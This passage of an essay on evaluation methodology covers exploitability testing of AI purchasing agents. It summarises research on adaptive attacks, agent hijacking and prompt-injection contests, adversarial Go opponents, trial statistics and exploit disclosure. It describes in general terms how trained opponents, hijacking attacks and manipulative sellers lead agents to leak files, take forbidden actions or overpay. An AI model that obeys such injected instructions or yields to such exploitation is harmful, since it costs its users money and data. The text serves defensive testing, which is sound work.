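Developers have understandable reasons to test for hijacking first. A hijacked agent can send away private files or empty an account in one step, and testers can easily check whether it did. Checking whether an agent overpaid is harder because testers need to know what a good deal would have been, which is often unclear outside a simple game. Some of the protection against hijacking may carry over to bargaining. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions from strangers should also ignore a counterparty that poses as an official and orders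 it to accept a price. But it has no similar reason to resist a seller who makes only honest offers and knows exactly when the agent will give in.

Developers already have most of what they need to look for such losses, including trained attackers, simulators and, in Vendy, an agent that buys and sells. They would mainly need to reward the attacker for making a profit instead of for making the agent disobey. Wang, Politi and colleagues did this in their profit-driven red teaming.

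## What should an exploitability test include?

A developer that rewarded its attacker for making a profit would still have to decide how to set up the test and how much to conclude from the result. No standard for testing the exploitability of frontier agents appears to exist yet. Most of the relevant advice comes from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs such as slightly altered images that make a neural network give a wrong answer.

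Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, because other researchers had quickly broken most of the defences proposed. Its central advice is to use *adaptive* attacks, which the tester tailors to the defence after studying it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that most defences eventually failed against stronger attacks.

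Developers of defences for language models then made the same mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### A fixed target and a measurable outcome

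The tester should freeze the agent and record everything that affects its choices, including the model version, instructions, tools, spending limits and reasoning effort. Small differences can matter a great deal, as adding rules to the prompt did in the bargaining games. The tester should also record whether the agent keeps its memory between encounters, since an agent that remembers a bad deal might avoid the next one.

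Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the exact model tested, with code to run it, so that others can look for mistakes. A company that won't release its model can at least keep an unchanged copy for later testers. The researchers also ask for a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can disprove a claim of robustness, because whoever made it can always reply that a successful attack was outside the rules.

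The environment itself should compute the score (for example, profit), as Wang, Politi and colleagues propose. An opponent trained on a judge's scores might learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had won by exploiting the scoring.

Some outcomes are hard to score automatically. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the large public contest that CAISI helped to study. In 39 of the contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. But most scenarios also required that the agent not mention the attack in its reply to the user, and a separate judge had to check the reply for this.

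An exploitability test should at least count the games in which a player's output does not correspond to any valid move. Wang, Politi and colleagues excluded these games, which kept their comparison clean. But a garbled order can cost a real company money, and even a score based on profit can miss that loss if such games are excluded.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five hijacking tasks with an average success rate of 57%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. Similarly, a test of an agent that buys and sells should report the largest losses as well as the average. It should also record both sides' results, since most negotiations aren't zero-sum.

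### Opponents with different access and budgets

A test should include attackers with black-box access and attackers with white-box access, both of which Nasr and colleagues consider. A black-box opponent, which sees only the agent's replies, shows what an outsider could do today. Giving the opponent the weights gives an idea of what could happen if the model leaked or somebody made a close copy.

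Carlini and colleagues say testers should assume, at every level of access, that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in computer security known as Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A price limit that changes with every purchase might qualify if the agent never reveals it, but a fixed habit of accepting the third offer would not, because anyone could discover it by negotiating with the agent a few times.

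Comparing opponents with different levels of access to the agent also checks the test. An opponent can ignore extra information, so one with more access should do at least as well as one with less. If an opponent with the agent's weights earns less than one that sees only the agent's replies, the tester probably did a poor job of searching for the strongest opponent.

Researchers disagree about how much computing to allow the opponent. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no real security. Tseng and colleagues instead report the attacker's computing as a share of the target's, because an agent that nobody can make perfect may still take too much computing to attack. The tester can satisfy both by plotting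 the opponent's success against the computing it used. Readers can then see how well the opponent does with the amount of computing a realistic attacker would have.

The curve should cover the computing or practice games used to prepare, as well as the number of attempts on the real agent. CAISI repeated each of its five hijacking attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of the search. If the result improves, the original search was too short. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, and the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

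The test also needs an untrained opponent for comparison, because some targets fail without any interference, as the kickers in Kick and Defend often did. Wang, Politi and colleagues ran 20 games against each target with the original opponent and 20 with the optimised one, which shows how much the opponent gained from training. Adding an ordinary skilled opponent helps to show whether the trained one found a weakness or became a better player.

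### New opponents after every fix

A repaired agent should be tested against newly trained opponents, as KataGo's repeated defeats showed. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that testing a defence with the attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness. CAISI found the same problem with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one that CAISI and AISI developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attack on some tasks and measured it on others, so the 81% does not come from tuning it to the test tasks.

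The new opponents should also start training from different points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack on KataGo by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, whereas an adversary that started from the final, ring-building version kept building rings. For attacks on image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well. Ten training runs against a language-model agent could be expensive, but a single failed run may only mean that the opponent got stuck.

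Using varied attack methods helps more than repeating nearly identical ones. The test should include human attackers, who found successful attacks in every scenario Nasr and colleagues gave them. However, OpenAI's GPT-Red later did much better than human testers in a different contest. For each scenario, the tester should report the best result any opponent achieved.

Next, the tester should try each successful opponent on other versions of the agent and on copies with different instructions. Attacks can transfer very unevenly between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model that could process them. Of the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Resisting exploits collected from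 weaker models is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit.

Some attacks also failed when repeated against the model they had originally beaten. Testers should therefore measure an exploit's success on fresh runs, not on the run where they found it. Otherwise, a search through thousands of attempts will pick out some that succeeded by luck.

### Thinking time and the cost of defence

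If the agent can think for longer before acting, the tester should repeat the test at several thinking times. More search helped KataGo much more against the gift attack than against the best ring attacks. Dziemian and colleagues made one small comparison with a language model, Kimi K2, and found that 30% of the rerun attacks worked when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it did not. Most of the other models in the contest had reasoning switched off, so their results may not describe the agents that customers use. Training at least one opponent against the agent at its longest thinking time is also worthwhile, because an opponent trained against a faster agent may lose to a slower one only because it no longer predicts the agent's actions correctly.

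A defence can also make an agent worse at its job, so Carlini and colleagues want every report to include performance when nobody is attacking. Tseng and colleagues knowingly accepted weaker ordinary play to gain robustness. The developer of a purchasing agent should have it negotiate with the same honest sellers before and after each fix, and report how many good deals it still closes and at what prices.

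### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose that a tester runs 300 independent trials and no opponent succeeds. Let p be the true chance of success in each trial. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The highest rate that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

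If opponents succeeded in 0.99% of encounters, a test of 300 trials would still have about a 5% chance of recording no successes. At that rate, opponents would succeed about 10,000 times in a million encounters. If a spending limit caps each loss at $500, those successes could cost up to $5 million.

| Trials with no success | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes in a million encounters at that rate |
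|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If an opponent never succeeds, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on its true success rate, at 95% confidence: three divided by the number of trials. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but 300 trials can't show that. A single success would raise the limit to about 1.6%. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 90% confidence, that an agent fails less than 5% of the time.

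The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A tester might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If an agent resists an opponent once, it will probably resist the same opponent in the same scenario again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

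### Why the limit covers only the opponents tested

The calculation applies only to the opponents in the test. When the gift adversary lost 200 games in a row to the retrained KataGo, the formula put that adversary's true win rate below about 1.5%, yet a new adversary soon won most of its games. The calculation was correct, but no informed attacker would have used the gift adversary again.

Kaur points out that if an agent fails only in situations that real opponents create all the time but the test rarely or never creates, the test will show few or no failures, however many trials it includes. To draw any conclusion about deployment, the tester has to assume that the opponents in the test resemble the ones the agent will meet. That assumption is especially doubtful for trained opponents, whose purpose is to find unusual situations.

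The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends an agent a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's sense. Similarly, 300 games against one trained opponent can measure that opponent's win rate precisely, but they are a single trial of whether training can produce a successful opponent. If five independent training runs all fail, the formula's upper limit on the success rate of such runs is still 45%. It would take 29 failed runs to bring that limit below 10%. If each run used the average amount of computing per adversary in the nine-round Go experiment, 29 runs would need about three quarters of the computing that trained the 2022 KataGo network.

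A failed search is also weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit if the search method is poor. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a trial of the method on a model known to have the problem. Carlini and colleagues advise testing any new attack on deliberately insecure models. For a purchasing agent, a developer could build a version with a known weakness and count how often the search finds it.

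The method must also distinguish bad agents from acceptable ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of dangerously exploitable agents and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed search then divides the odds that the agent is dangerous by nine, because the method fails against 90% of acceptable agents but only 10% of dangerous ones. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable agents, perhaps because it counts any small profit as a success, a failed search reduces the odds by only a third.

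Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when the model had refused. They then used the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger sample would be. When they used 900 prompts to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. The larger samples came from the same source as the smaller ones, so the method helps estimate what will happen when a model answers many more prompts of the same kind, but not what an opponent will find by adapting to the model.

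### Does passing give false assurance?

When Carlini and colleagues published their own checklist, they warned that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, that some of the strongest defences failed to satisfy them all, and that following the list without thinking would probably do harm. A developer could likewise run every part of the test described here with badly trained opponents and get an excellent result.

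Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether, because the absence of failures is informative when failures are fairly common. If the question is whether a model fails 1% of the time or half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. If the question is whether it fails 0.01% of the time or half as often, a single failure is about 26 times as strong as evidence. A moderately sized test can therefore rule out a weakness that the tested opponents exploit often, but not one they exploit rarely.

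The danger is mostly in how people describe the result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees about agents with dangerous abilities, identifies the main risk as people treating such guarantees as unconditional. A claim such as "our agent is robust to exploitation" encourages that mistake. A better claim would be that, across a stated number of independent training runs, no opponent trained with up to a stated amount of computing earned over $2 more per deal against a named version of the agent than an untrained opponent did.

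Developers rarely give such details. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Publishing those numbers would take almost no effort. A passing result should expire when the developer changes the model or its instructions, and ideally when much stronger opponents become available.

### Who should run the tests?

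Developers are best placed to run the most demanding tests, since they have the weights, the computing power and detailed knowledge of the defences. But they also have a reason to stop searching for exploits once the results look good. Kaur considers this a conflict of interest that better methods can't remove, and wants independent bodies to assess whether a test's design supports the developer's claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, similarly object that developers grade the severity of jailbreak reports about their own models, often by unpublished standards, and benefit from low grades.

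Outside testers have found problems that developers could fix. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But giving outsiders deep access also creates risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned that even low-level access could help attackers study a system, and that the industry has no common rules for granting or withdrawing access.

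Dividing the work between the developer and an outside body would avoid much of this problem. The developer could use its own computers to train the opponents whose training requires the agent's weights. The outside body could choose some of the scenarios, keep them secret until the test, and check the number of runs and the scoring. It could also train its own opponents through the ordinary customer interface.

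### Should testers publish the exploits they find?

Publishing exploits worked well in Go, where Wu improved KataGo using the attacks that Tseng and colleagues found. The worst immediate consequence was that some people lost games. Publishing an exploit against an agent that handles money is different, because anyone who reads it could use it before the developer has a fix.

As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but withheld most of the successful attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The team also published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. These give other researchers real examples to study, but people who have built agents on Qwen bear the risk.

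Total secrecy also does harm, because customers can't protect themselves from an exploit that only the developer knows about, and other developers whose models share the weakness may never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks that involve biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because researchers who join may be unable to discuss their findings even after a fix. Gleave also worked on the robot and Go studies. The two propose a time-limited embargo, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently and alert every affected developer. Computer security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988.

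Many companies are not ready to receive even private reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported programmes that reward people for reporting ways around a model's safeguards.

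An exploit that stays within the rules of a negotiation may be harder still to report. A seller who has learned when an agent gives in hasn't broken into anything or obtained forbidden information, so the finding may not fit a programme for reporting security flaws or jailbreaks. The model's developer also may not be the one losing money. It would be sensible for testers to tell both the developer and the businesses that use the agent, give them a fixed period to respond, and then publish the type of weakness and its measured cost, but not the exact messages.

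### Is the cost worth it for low-stakes agents?

A full test may cost more than the losses it prevents. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, robustness may not be worth even a small loss of ordinary performance. The same reasoning applies to testing. Suppose a company's agent makes 2,000 small purchases a year, and an exploit works in 1% of them and costs $5 each time. The company would lose $100 a year, so a spending limit and occasional price checks would make more sense than training opponents.

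Kaur offers a way to match the number of trials to the stakes. Suppose an unsafe agent fails in 1% of trials, a safe one fails half as often, and the tester initially considers the two equally likely. If releasing an unsafe agent would be twice as bad as delaying a safe one, 138 trials without a failure are enough to justify release. If it would be 100 times as bad, the tester needs 915. If the unsafe agent instead fails in 0.01% of trials, and the safe one still fails half as often, the 100-times case requires 92,097.

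The stakes also depend on how many businesses use the same agent. If 50,000 companies each lost $100 a year to the same exploit, the total would be $5 million a year, but no single company would have reason to pay for a test. The agent's provider could test the shared model once for all of them. Each company would then need to check only what it had changed, such as the agent's instructions, tools and spending limits.
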